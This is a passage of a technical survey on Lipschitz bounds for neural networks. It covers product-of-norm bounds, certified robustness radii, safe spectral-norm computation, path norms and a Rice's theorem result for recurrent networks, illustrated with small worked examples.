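# Weight-norm and Lipschitz bounds as certificates of neural network behavior

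## Networks, norms and Lipschitz constants

A neural network is a function that uses simple arithmetic to turn one list of numbers into another. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs one score per category. Anyone who has the network's file can read its weights exactly, but there are too many possible inputs to run the network on all of them. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, allows 256^784 different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits.

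A Lipschitz bound avoids part of this difficulty. It is a number K, computed from the weights, such that the output provably never changes by more than K times the change in the input, even for inputs that nobody has tried. The bound concerns only sensitivity, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why this property is singled out. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat in a picture, so a general proof that a classifier is correct is unrealistic. One can still write down properties that a decent classifier ought to have. Researchers have most often studied robustness, which means that a small change to the input should leave the output unchanged.

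### What a network computes

Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and two operations. The first doubles the input and adds one, and the second replaces any negative result with zero. Together they compute max(0, 2x + 1), so 3 goes to 7 and −2 goes to 0.

Larger networks repeat this pattern with vectors. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. Mathematicians call Wx + b an affine map. After it comes an activation function, which usually acts on each coordinate separately. A very popular one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. A network with three layers then looks like this:

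f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Numbers travel through the network in one direction, which is why it is called a feed-forward network. Without the activations, the three affine maps would combine into a single affine map, and the extra layers would add nothing. Convolutional layers, which are standard in image recognition, are also affine maps, although they look different in code.

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps them in the same order and so never changes the prediction.

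### Lengths, balls and the stretch of a matrix

The Euclidean length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) has length 5. The distance between two inputs is the length of their difference, and the ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

A matrix can stretch some vectors more than others. For example, diag(3, 1) triples the first coordinate of a pair and leaves the second unchanged. It turns (1, 0) into (3, 0), which is three times as long, and leaves (0, 1) unchanged. It turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), which is about 2.24 times as long. No vector grows by more than a factor of 3, and this largest possible factor is the spectral norm of the matrix. It equals the largest of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches along certain perpendicular directions (here 3 and 1). Adding a bias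 b doesn't change the difference between two outputs, because (Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b) = W(x − x′).

A change can also be measured in other ways. Brightening every pixel of the 28-by-28 image by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a change whose Euclidean length is 0.28, whose largest coordinate is 0.01 and whose coordinates sum to 7.84. Each measure has its own matrix norm, as listed in *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021). Ignoring signs, the norm is the largest column sum of the matrix when changes are measured by the sum of their coordinates, and the largest row sum when they are measured by their largest coordinate. The map that adds two numbers has norm 1 under the sum measure, 2 under the largest-coordinate measure and about 1.41 under Euclidean length, so a bound means little unless the measure is specified. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan,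 2026), a systematic review of the field, follows common practice in using Euclidean length by default.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where the double bars stand for length. For an affine map, K is the spectral norm of its matrix. For ReLU, K is 1, because two numbers never end up further apart after ReLU than they were before it. Other activations have constants of their own. Luo and colleagues put tanh at 1, the smoother activation GELU at about 1.13 and the S-shaped sigmoid at 1/4, where earlier papers had given 1 for the sigmoid. The older figure still works as an upper limit, only it is four times too large.

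Continuity is a weaker condition than having a Lipschitz constant. It requires that the output change as little as we like if the input changes little enough, but it doesn't limit the rate of change. The square root is continuous, but between 0 and 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a hundred times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit closer to zero, so the square root has no Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz condition became famous because of this distinction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903) wanted to know when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Continuity was not enough to guarantee this, so he required that the output change at most in proportion to the input.

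Brau and colleagues also point out that a classifier's Lipschitz constant describes its logits, not its predicted class. The predicted class jumps from one label to another as the input crosses a decision boundary, so it isn't continuous and can't have a Lipschitz constant.

Standard feed-forward networks have a Lipschitz constant, but the attention layers in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, generally don't. An attention layer multiplies the input by itself, so the result gets steeper as the input gets larger, much as x² does. Luo and colleagues collect Lipschitz bounds for attention that hold when the input lies inside a ball of given radius. These bounds grow with the radius and with the length of the text.

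The Lipschitz constant of a function of one variable is its steepest slope, which is easy to confuse with its average slope or its slope at a particular point. Suppose g(x) equals 0 up to x = 1, rises in a straight line to 5 at x = 1.1, and stays at 5 after that. Its slope at x = 0 is 0, and its average slope between 0 and 10 is 0.5. Its Lipschitz constant is 50, the slope of the steep stretch, even though that stretch takes up only a hundredth of the interval. Measuring the slope at a few random points in the interval would probably give 0 every time.

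Real networks show the same gap. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, warn that the average steepness over the training data can be far below the maximum over the same data, and so can't support claims about the Lipschitz constant. They also trained a small classifier on points in a square, with three classes. Its largest steepness was about 136 at the training points and about 144 across a million points spread densely over the square. The steepest places lay near the decision boundary, where the network switches from one class to another. A million samples cover a two-dimensional square fairly well, but not a space with 784 dimensions. In any number of dimensions, the largest sampled value is only a lower bound on the constant, since a steeper point may lie between the samples.

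### Global and local constants

The constant of 50 for g is global, meaning that it covers all inputs. Often only inputs near a given one matter, and then the local constant, the smallest K that works for all pairs within a stated region, can be far smaller. A local constant must be given with its region because its value depends on that region. For g, the local constant is 0 on the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 0, which in one dimension is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. On the ball of radius 2 it is 50, because that ball contains the steep stretch.

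As the region shrinks, the local Lipschitz constant approaches the network's steepness at the center. In experiments by Xu and Sivaranjani (2025, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*), computed upper bounds on local constants came close to the exact steepness at the center once the ball was small enough.

The term "locally Lipschitz continuous" can mislead, as Splittgerber (2026) points out in *ExLipBaB*. Mathematicians use it for a function where every point has some neighborhood, however small, on which some Lipschitz constant holds. The function x² meets this definition but has no global constant. The definition specifies neither the constant nor the size of the neighborhood, so it guarantees nothing about any particular input.

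### Where the steepness of a ReLU network comes from

For functions of many variables, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Its spectral norm at a point is the steepness of the function there in the steepest direction.

ReLU networks have Jacobians of a particularly simple kind. At a given input each ReLU is either on (it passes its number through) or off (it puts out zero). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, nothing but affine maps remains, and the three-layer network above has the Jacobian

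J = W₃ Λ₂ W₂ Λ₁ W₁,

where Λ₁ and Λ₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each ReLU that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and J is the same throughout it. The function g is itself such a network, since g(x) = 50 ReLU(x − 1) − 50 ReLU(x − 1.1). It has three regions, with slopes 0, 50 and 0.

Splittgerber proves that the global Lipschitz constant of any continuous piecewise linear network equals the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all the regions on which the network is linear. A straight line between two inputs passes through finitely many regions, and in each one the output changes by at most that region's norm times the length of the line inside it. The total change is therefore at most the largest norm times the distance between the inputs. Two inputs in the region with the largest norm reach this bound exactly if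 they differ along the direction that its Jacobian stretches most. The same argument works for a ball, using only the regions that overlap it, because a straight line between two points of a ball stays inside the ball.

The borders between regions need care because the function has a kink there and no single slope. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an example where the programming library PyTorch computes the wrong slope. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for a vanishingly small share of all possible weights.

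A bigger obstacle is the number of regions, since a layer of d ReLUs has up to 2^d on/off patterns. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so every known method has a worst-case running time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Researchers are therefore interested in upper bounds that are quick to compute, especially the product of the layers' norms.

### Certificates, sound checks and complete checks

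An upper bound can prove something even when it is larger than the true value. Suppose someone wants to know whether a sofa, still in its carton, will fit through a door. If the carton fits, so will the sofa. If the carton doesn't fit, the sofa might still fit once it is unpacked. This check is sound because it never approves a sofa that doesn't fit, but it is incomplete because it fails to approve some sofas that do.

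Testing a network on a batch of slightly altered inputs is a complete but unsound check of robustness. It is complete because every robust network passes, and unsound because a fragile network also passes if the test misses the inputs on which it fails.

A certificate is a result computed from the weights, sometimes together with the outputs at given inputs, that proves a stated property of the network's behavior. If an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is small enough, the property holds. If the bound is too large, the answer is what Brau and colleagues call "unknown". They also stress that robustness and certifiability are separate. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier, by contrast, is easy to certify but may not be robust. A simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if those distances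 are tiny, the certificate proves only that the classifier is stable against tiny changes.

### The 2013 origin

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could flip an image classifier's prediction by changing the image so slightly that a person would see no difference. They named such inputs adversarial examples. According to Brau and colleagues, Biggio and coworkers independently made a similar finding in computer security, showing that an attacker could evade a trained classifier by altering its input. The theory of why this happens is still unfinished, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent addition.

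A ReLU network is continuous because it is a chain of continuous steps, although Szegedy and colleagues' abstract describes what networks learn as "discontinuous". "Steep" would have been closer, and the same paper bounds how steep a network can be. It does this layer by layer, using the fact that ReLU never increases distances and that a layer of weights stretches them by at most its largest singular value. Szegedy and colleagues computed these values for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, and found that they were large. They noted that small values would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but that large values don't show that there are any.

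## From layer norms to a guaranteed prediction

The layer-by-layer bound of Szegedy and colleagues rests on one fact about functions applied in sequence. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant A, h has constant B, and the output of g becomes the input of h. Two inputs at distance d leave g at most A·d apart, and they leave h at most B·A·d apart. In symbols,

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ B ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ BA ‖x − x′‖,

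so the constant of the composition is at most the product of the two constants.

### The product bound

A feed-forward network is a long composition, so it is enough to know the constant of each step. An affine map contributes the spectral norm of its matrix, whatever its bias. ReLU contributes a factor of one, for vectors as for single numbers: no coordinate of the difference between two vectors grows, so the length of that difference doesn't either. For a network with three weight matrices, multiplying these factors gives

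K ≤ ‖W₃‖ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖,

where double bars around a matrix stand for its spectral norm. This is the product bound.

Other activation functions multiply the bound by their own Lipschitz constants. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the bound in this general form in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* and call it the "trivial bound". For a network with three sigmoid layers, using a constant of 1/4 per layer instead of the older value of 1 makes the bound 64 times smaller.

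Accounts of the bound's origin differ. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such bound for a neural network. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) trace bounds of this type to work by Bartlett in 1996.

### A network small enough to check by hand

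Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = diag(3, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 3).

W₁ triples the first coordinate and W₂ triples the second. Since ReLU(3z) = 3·ReLU(z), the whole network computes 3·ReLU(x). Its Lipschitz constant is 3, because two inputs with positive coordinates end up three times as far apart and no pair is stretched by more than that. But both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9.

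These numbers differ by a factor of three because the two matrices stretch different directions. W₁ stretches (1, 0) by 3 and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, while W₂ does the reverse, so no vector is stretched by 3 twice. The product bound allows for that possibility because a spectral norm measures how much a matrix can stretch a vector, but not in which direction. Kuang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for a single weight matrix with its bias and activation, apart from special cases, but with two weight matrices it can already be too large.

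### Residual blocks, convolutions and pooling

Image classifiers contain parts other than plain matrices and ReLUs, and each needs its own rule for bounding its Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) collects most of the rules that follow.

If a network adds the outputs of two functions with Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, the sum has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂. The main case is a residual block, which computes x + g(x), where the branch g is a short stack of layers. The connection that carries x past the branch has constant 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 plus the branch's constant. This bound can be far from exact. If g(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. If a network instead concatenates the two outputs, the constant is at most √(L₁² + L₂²).

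Scaman and Virmaux apply these rules in AutoLip, an algorithm that works through any sequence of differentiable operations. For ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|, with ω positive, it adds 1/2 for the logarithm term to 1/2 + ω for the absolute value. In this case, the total of 1 + ω is the exact Lipschitz constant.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is a linear map, so it has a spectral norm, but its full matrix is enormous. With an input of 64 channels of 56 by 56 pixels, the matrix has 200,704 columns. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the norm using a much smaller matrix W′, which holds the kernel's weights with one row per output channel. If n is the largest number of kernel positions that cover the same pixel, the norm of the convolution lies between ‖W′‖ and √n·‖W′‖. For a 3-by-3 kernel that moves one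 pixel at a time, n is 9, so the upper bound is three times the lower. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) reports that some earlier work used ‖W′‖ alone as a stand-in for the layer's norm. That may be adequate for guiding training, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the norm, and ‖W′‖ is only a lower bound.

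Max-pooling replaces each window of pixels by its largest value. Taking a maximum never magnifies a change, so the layer has constant 1 if the windows don't overlap. Scaman and Virmaux list 1 for max-pooling without this condition, which is wrong when windows overlap. If the windows are 3 by 3 and start two pixels apart, one pixel can lie in four windows and be the largest in all of them. Raising it by 0.1 then raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a change of length 0.2, so the constant is 2. In general, the constant is again √n, where n is the largest number of windows that share a pixel. Average pooling has a smaller constant, which is 1/2 for separate 2-by-2 windows.

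Batch normalization, which many image networks apply after each convolution, multiplies every channel by one number and adds another. Both numbers are fixed once training ends, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest multiplier in absolute value. A bound that omits this constant is worthless, because the multipliers can undo any limit on the convolution's weights. Finlay and colleagues found that three of the four papers they compared omitted it. Because a convolution followed by batch normalization is one linear map, Tsuzuku and colleagues compute a single norm for the pair, which is never larger than the product of the two separate norms.

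### The certified radius

A bound on the logits becomes a statement about the prediction through the margin. Let L be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logits, and move the input by a vector δ. The logits then change by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖. For class j to overtake the predicted class i, logit i has to fall or logit j has to rise, and a change of fixed length closes the gap fastest if it is shared equally between them. Each then moves by L‖δ‖/√2, which closes the gap by √2·L‖δ‖. So the difference between any two logits is √2·L-Lipschitz. The margin is the predicted class's smallest lead over any rival, and the prediction can't change as long as

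‖δ‖ < margin / (√2·L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The factor is √2 because the whole logit vector moves by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖, so two logits can't both move that far. Finlay and colleagues give a version with 2 in place of √2, which follows if both logits may move by the full L‖δ‖. Using √2 makes every radius 41% larger.

In the small network, the input (1, 0.2) becomes (3, 0.2) after the first matrix and (3, 0.6) after the second, so the margin is 2.4. With the product bound of 9, the certified radius is 2.4/(9√2) ≈ 0.189. With the true constant of 3, it is 0.566. No method could certify a larger radius, because the two logits are equal wherever the two input coordinates are equal, and the nearest such point, (0.6, 0.6), is exactly 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.566 away. A bound three times too large therefore reduces the certified radius by two thirds, but the prediction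 is still guaranteed within the smaller radius.

The rule should use logits rather than softmax probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the small network's probabilities have a product bound of 4.5. But two probabilities differ by at most 1, so using them would cap the radius at 1/(4.5√2) ≈ 0.157, no matter how large the margin between the logits.

The Lipschitz constant means little without the margin, as Tsuzuku and colleagues point out. Dividing the last layer of a classifier by ten also divides the network's Lipschitz constant and every margin by ten. The predictions and radii don't change, and the network is no more robust.

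#### One constant per pair of classes

The factor √2·L covers the worst pair of logits that any last layer with the same norm could have. Anyone who can read the last layer can do better. Let wᵢ be the row of the last weight matrix that produces logit i, and let L′ bound the constant of everything before that layer. The lead of class i over class j is then L′·‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖-Lipschitz, and the certified radius is the smallest value of

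(logit i − logit j) / (L′·‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖)

over all rivals j. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version in their experiments. It never gives a smaller radius than the simple rule with the product bound, because the distance between two rows is at most √2 times the norm of the matrix.

In the small network, L′ is 3 and the rows of W₂ are (1, 0) and (0, 3), which lie √10 ≈ 3.16 apart. The radius at (1, 0.2) rises by about a third, from 0.189 to 2.4/(3 × 3.16) ≈ 0.253, and the extra computation is one subtraction of two rows.

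#### Certified robust accuracy

A radius describes one input. To describe a classifier, researchers count the test inputs that it classifies correctly and that also have a certified radius of at least some chosen ε. Their share of the test set is the certified robust accuracy at ε. Here are four test inputs for the small network, all with class 1 as the true label:

| Input | Prediction | Radius with L = 9 | Radius with L = 3 |
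|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | class 1 | 0.189 | 0.566 |
| (2, 0.5) | class 1 | 0.354 | 1.061 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | class 1 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| (0.3, 1.5) | class 2 | 0.283 | 0.849 |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%. At ε = 0.25, certified robust accuracy is 25% with the product bound and 50% with the true constant. The last input doesn't count toward either figure because its prediction, though provably stable, is wrong.

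As Tsuzuku and colleagues note, someone running the classifier can compute the radius for each new input without a label, and send inputs with a small radius to a slower and more careful check. Certified robust accuracy, which does require labels, is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy on a given test set when an attacker may move every input by any distance below ε.

### Computing the spectral norm from the safe side

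All of these certificates require upper bounds on the layers' spectral norms. Power iteration, the classical way to compute a spectral norm, underestimates it.

Power iteration starts with a random vector u of length 1. It multiplies u by W and then by the transpose of W (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round amplifies the part of u that W stretches most, so the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm. For diag(3, 1) and a start in the direction (1, 1), the first three estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. They approach 3 from below because each is the stretch of one vector, and the spectral norm is the largest stretch over all vectors.

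Power iteration can underestimate a norm if it starts from an unlucky vector. If u is (0, 1) for W₁ and (1, 0) for W₂, it gives 1 for both matrices, however long it runs. The supposed bound for the small network is then 1, and the radius at (1, 0.2) is 1.70, three times the distance to the decision boundary. A random start almost never falls exactly on such a vector, but it can come close to one, and the estimate then takes many rounds to rise.

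Delattre and colleagues measured how slowly power iteration converges on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Its estimates were on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Some runs needed 5,000 rounds to converge fully. In a network with 50 layers, underestimating every layer by 3.3% would shrink the product to less than a fifth of its proper value. The product bound is often loose enough to absorb such an error, but proving that it is requires a better bound.

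Delattre and colleagues also found a case in ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, where a computed upper bound was too low. An earlier method uses a formula that bounds the norm of a convolution from above, but evaluates it with power iteration. For one layer, the method gave 2.03, while the norm is about 2.05.

#### Gram iteration

The safe alternative starts with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. For diag(3, 1), it is √10 ≈ 3.162.

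To sharpen this, Delattre and colleagues replace the matrix G by GᵀG, its transpose times itself, which squares every singular value. The largest one pulls away from the rest, and the others count for less and less in the sum. Taking a square root at the end undoes the squaring. One step turns diag(3, 1) into diag(9, 1), with Frobenius norm √82 ≈ 9.055, whose square root is 3.009. Another step gives diag(81, 1), and the fourth root of its Frobenius norm is 3.00006. With singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the bound after t − 1 steps is

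(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t) ≥ σ₁.

Delattre and colleagues call this Gram iteration. Every intermediate value is a valid upper bound, so the iteration can stop at any point. The matrix entries grow quickly, so an implementation rescales the matrix at each step. It must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result may not be an upper bound. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that other matrix norms can replace the Frobenius norm, as long as the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms.

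On the random matrices, Gram iteration's estimate was 0.0007% too high after 10 steps, which took 1.8 milliseconds. Power iteration, whose estimates approach the true value from below, took 104 milliseconds to reach similar accuracy. A full singular value decomposition, which computes all the singular values, took about 1.5 seconds.

At the edges of an image, a convolution's kernel extends past the picture, and most networks fill in zeros there. If the image instead wraps around to its opposite edge, a Fourier transform breaks the layer's giant matrix into many small blocks, which Gram iteration can process in parallel. Delattre and colleagues do this, so their bound applies to the wrap-around layer. In ResNet18, the values for the wrap-around and zero-padded layers differ by less than 1% in every layer, and the wrap-around value is usually higher, which is the safe direction for an upper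 bound. For one layer, though, their method gives 4.39, while power iteration on the zero-padded layer gives 4.41. Power iteration can only underestimate the norm, so 4.39 isn't an upper bound for the layer the network uses.

Power iteration can also yield an upper bound, though only with high probability. Tsuzuku and colleagues add a safety term to the estimate that depends on the matrix's size and on how much the estimate rose in the last round. With a single random start, the resulting bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of just over 20%. Taking the largest bound from 128 independent starts reduces the chance of failure to below one in a trillion.

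#### What it costs

Delattre and colleagues ran Gram iteration on all of ResNet18 in 0.04 seconds and on all of ResNet152 in 0.26 seconds, using one graphics processor. This computation only has to run once for a trained network. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network to get the logits, plus a division. The weights keep changing during training, so Tsuzuku and colleagues update their estimates at each step, which takes roughly as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

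Searching the input space, by comparison, is impractical for networks with more than a few inputs. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a network with two weight matrices. They could use a grid search as a reference only for networks with up to about five inputs. With ten values per input, a grid has 100,000 points for five inputs and 10^784 points for a 28-by-28 image. Even a complete grid search would give only a lower bound on the constant.

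### Other norms that give sound bounds

The composition argument also works with measures of length other than the Euclidean one. Finlay and colleagues state the product bound for any choice of measures, provided that each layer's output is measured the same way as the next layer's input. If the measure is the largest coordinate, each layer's factor is the largest absolute row sum of its weight matrix. If the measure is the sum of absolute coordinates, the factor is the largest absolute column sum. Both can be computed directly, without an iterative method.

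The formula for the radius depends on how changes in the logits are measured. If L limits the largest change in any single logit, two logits can move by the full amount in opposite directions, so the radius is margin/(2L). If L limits the sum of all the changes, the radius is margin/L. In both cases, the radius is a distance in the measure used for the input. For the small network at (1, 0.2), the true constant under the largest-coordinate measure is again 3, which gives a radius of 0.4. This radius is exact, because changing both inputs by 0.4 can lead to (0.6, 0.6).

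Multiplying the layers' Frobenius norms gives a valid bound for Euclidean length, because a matrix's Frobenius norm is never below its spectral norm. But this bound can be much looser than the product of spectral norms. For example, the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 31.6. The spectral norm is also at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, both computed from absolute values. For the identity matrix, this tighter bound equals 1.

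#### Path norms

All these products have the weakness shown by the small network, because they treat each layer separately. Path norms instead follow the weights along whole paths, each running from one input through one unit in each layer to one output. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, then add up the results for all paths that end at the same output. Neyshabur and coworkers studied such sums in 2015 for networks with a single output. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended them to networks with biases, pooling, skip connections and several outputs, but not to self-attention.

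The path sum limits how sensitive the output is to the input. At any input, the slope of an output with respect to one input coordinate is the sum of the weight products along the paths from that coordinate whose ReLUs are all on. Including every path and taking the absolute value of each product can't make the total smaller. So if no input coordinate changes by more than t, the output changes by at most t times its path sum. Gonon and colleagues prove this for any of the usual norms on the output, but they always measure the input change by its largest coordinate.

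For a plain ReLU network, the path sums can be computed without listing the paths, by setting the biases to zero, replacing every weight with its absolute value and running the network once on an input of all ones. In the small network, (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) and then (3, 3). Each output has a path sum of 3, which is exactly right because the weight of 3 in W₁ and the weight of 3 in W₂ lie on different paths and are never multiplied together.

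The table compares the bounds for this network. "Largest" measures the size of a change by its largest coordinate, and "sum" by the sum of its coordinates, both ignoring signs.

| Weight statistic | Input measure | Output measure | Bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | Euclidean | Euclidean | 9 | 3 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | Euclidean | Euclidean | 10 | 3 |
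| Product of largest row sums | largest | largest | 9 | 3 |
| Product of largest column sums | sum | sum | 9 | 3 |
| Largest path sum | largest | largest | 3 | 3 |
| Total of the path sums | largest | sum | 6 | 6 |

Gonon and colleagues prove that the largest path sum never exceeds the product of the largest row sums. Rewriting the same function with suitable weights makes the two equal. The product can be very large even when the path sums are zero, as with diag(1000, 0) followed by diag(0, 1000). *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) covers networks with one hidden layer and measures the output by the sum of its coordinates. In that setting, the path norm equals the layer-by-layer product only if all rows of the first matrix have the same sum of absolute values. The rows of W₁ have sums of 3 and 1, and the product is 12, twice the path norm.

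Neither the path-norm bound nor the product of spectral norms is always smaller. The largest coordinate of an input change is at most its Euclidean length, so the length of the vector of path sums also gives a Euclidean bound. For the small network this is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, less than half the product bound, and the certified radius at (1, 0.2) rises from 0.189 to 0.4. But for a single layer that adds up 100 inputs, the spectral norm is 10 and the path sum is 100. Both bounds are sound, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

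In large networks, the number of paths makes the total very large. Gonon and colleagues computed a total of 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a standard ResNet18, and for deeper versions the result was too large for the 32-bit number format they used. Setting a weight to zero removes every path through it, and after 19 rounds of removing small weights and retraining, the total for ResNet18 fell to about 10¹⁷.

A variant squares the product of the weights along each path, adds the squares, and takes the square root. Its reported value for ResNet18 is only about 250, but it isn't a Lipschitz bound. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) has two paths, each with a product of 1, so the variant gives √2, while the function's slope is 2 for positive x.

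## What can be decided by reading the weights

The small network computes 3·ReLU(x) with the matrices diag(3, 1) and diag(1, 3), and its product bound is 9. Other pairs of matrices compute the same function but have different bounds. The bound is 3 for diag(3, 3) followed by the identity matrix, and 9,000 for diag(3000, 1) followed by diag(0.001, 3). The true Lipschitz constant is 3 in each case because it depends only on the function, while the product bound also depends on the matrices used to represent it.

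Computer scientists have studied this distinction since the 1950s. Their best-known theorem about it seems to rule out proving facts about a program's behavior by examining its text, which is what a norm bound is meant to do.

### Properties of the function and properties of the weights

A property of a network is extensional if any two networks that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Any other property is intensional and depends at least partly on how the network is built. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give running time as an example of an intensional property and robustness to small input changes as an extensional one. A network's Lipschitz constant, its margins and the true distance from an input to the decision boundary are extensional. Properties such as "the first matrix has spectral norm at most 3"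 and "the product bound is at most 9" are intensional.

ReLU networks have many equivalent forms because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. Dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and each hidden unit can have its own α. Kuang and colleagues prove that this rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large, which shrinks the certified radius accordingly. At the input (1, 0.2), the simple rule gives a radius of 0.566 for the version with bound 3 and about 0.0002 for the version with bound 9,000.

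Rescaling the weights can also tighten a bound without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues took a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 100 units per layer and searched for the rescaling with the smallest product bound. The search took 31 seconds and lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94.

Even the best bound over all rescalings is intensional, because it can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose someone adds two hidden units to the small network, both computing ReLU(1000x₁), with outgoing weights of 1 and −1 to the same output. The two units cancel, so the function is unchanged. But under any rescaling, the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights has absolute value 1,000, so the product bound can't fall below 1,000.

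### Rice's theorem

H. G. Rice published his theorem in 1953. It concerns programs in general, which may run forever on some inputs. Two programs compute the same function if they halt on the same inputs and give the same results there. A property of programs is nontrivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem is:

For any nontrivial extensional property, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

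To decide a property of programs, an algorithm must halt on every program and answer 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't (*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem*, 2026).

The usual proof starts from the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could decide some nontrivial extensional property P. We can assume that a program that runs forever on every input lacks P, because otherwise we could make the same argument about the opposite property. Some other program q has P. To find out whether a program m halts on an input x, we write a program r that runs m on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever q does. If m halts on x, then r computes the same function as q and has P. If m runs forever on x, then r runs forever on every input and lacks P. An algorithm that decides P could therefore be used to decide whether m halts on x, and Turing proved in 1936 that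 no algorithm can do this in every case.

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. It also doesn't cover intensional questions, such as whether a program has more than a hundred lines.

### The version for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs one at a time and updates a vector, called its state, at each step. Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for RNN machines, an idealized model of such networks.

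An RNN machine has an unlimited row of registers, each of which is either empty or holds a natural number. Four of its instructions come from a simple counting machine called an abacus: halt, set a register to zero, add one, and subtract one. The add and subtract instructions jump to another instruction if the register's contents don't allow the operation, so the program can branch and loop. Three other instructions add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, and apply ReLU. All numbers are exact fractions, and each takes up three registers, for its sign, numerator and denominator. The input is a finite sequence of vectors, and so is the output if the machine halts.

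The proof shows that abacus machines and RNN machines can run each other's programs. An abacus machine can carry out the three vector instructions step by step, and an RNN machine already has all the abacus instructions. Since abacus machines compute the same functions as Turing machines, RNN machines do too. Every nontrivial property of the functions RNN machines compute is therefore undecidable.

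Dantsin and Wolpert use robustness as their main example. They call a machine robust if its function is continuous, and mention that one could require a Lipschitz condition instead. What this means depends on how one measures the distance between two sequences, and they give three measures:

- For sequences of the same length, the distance can be the largest difference between corresponding vectors.
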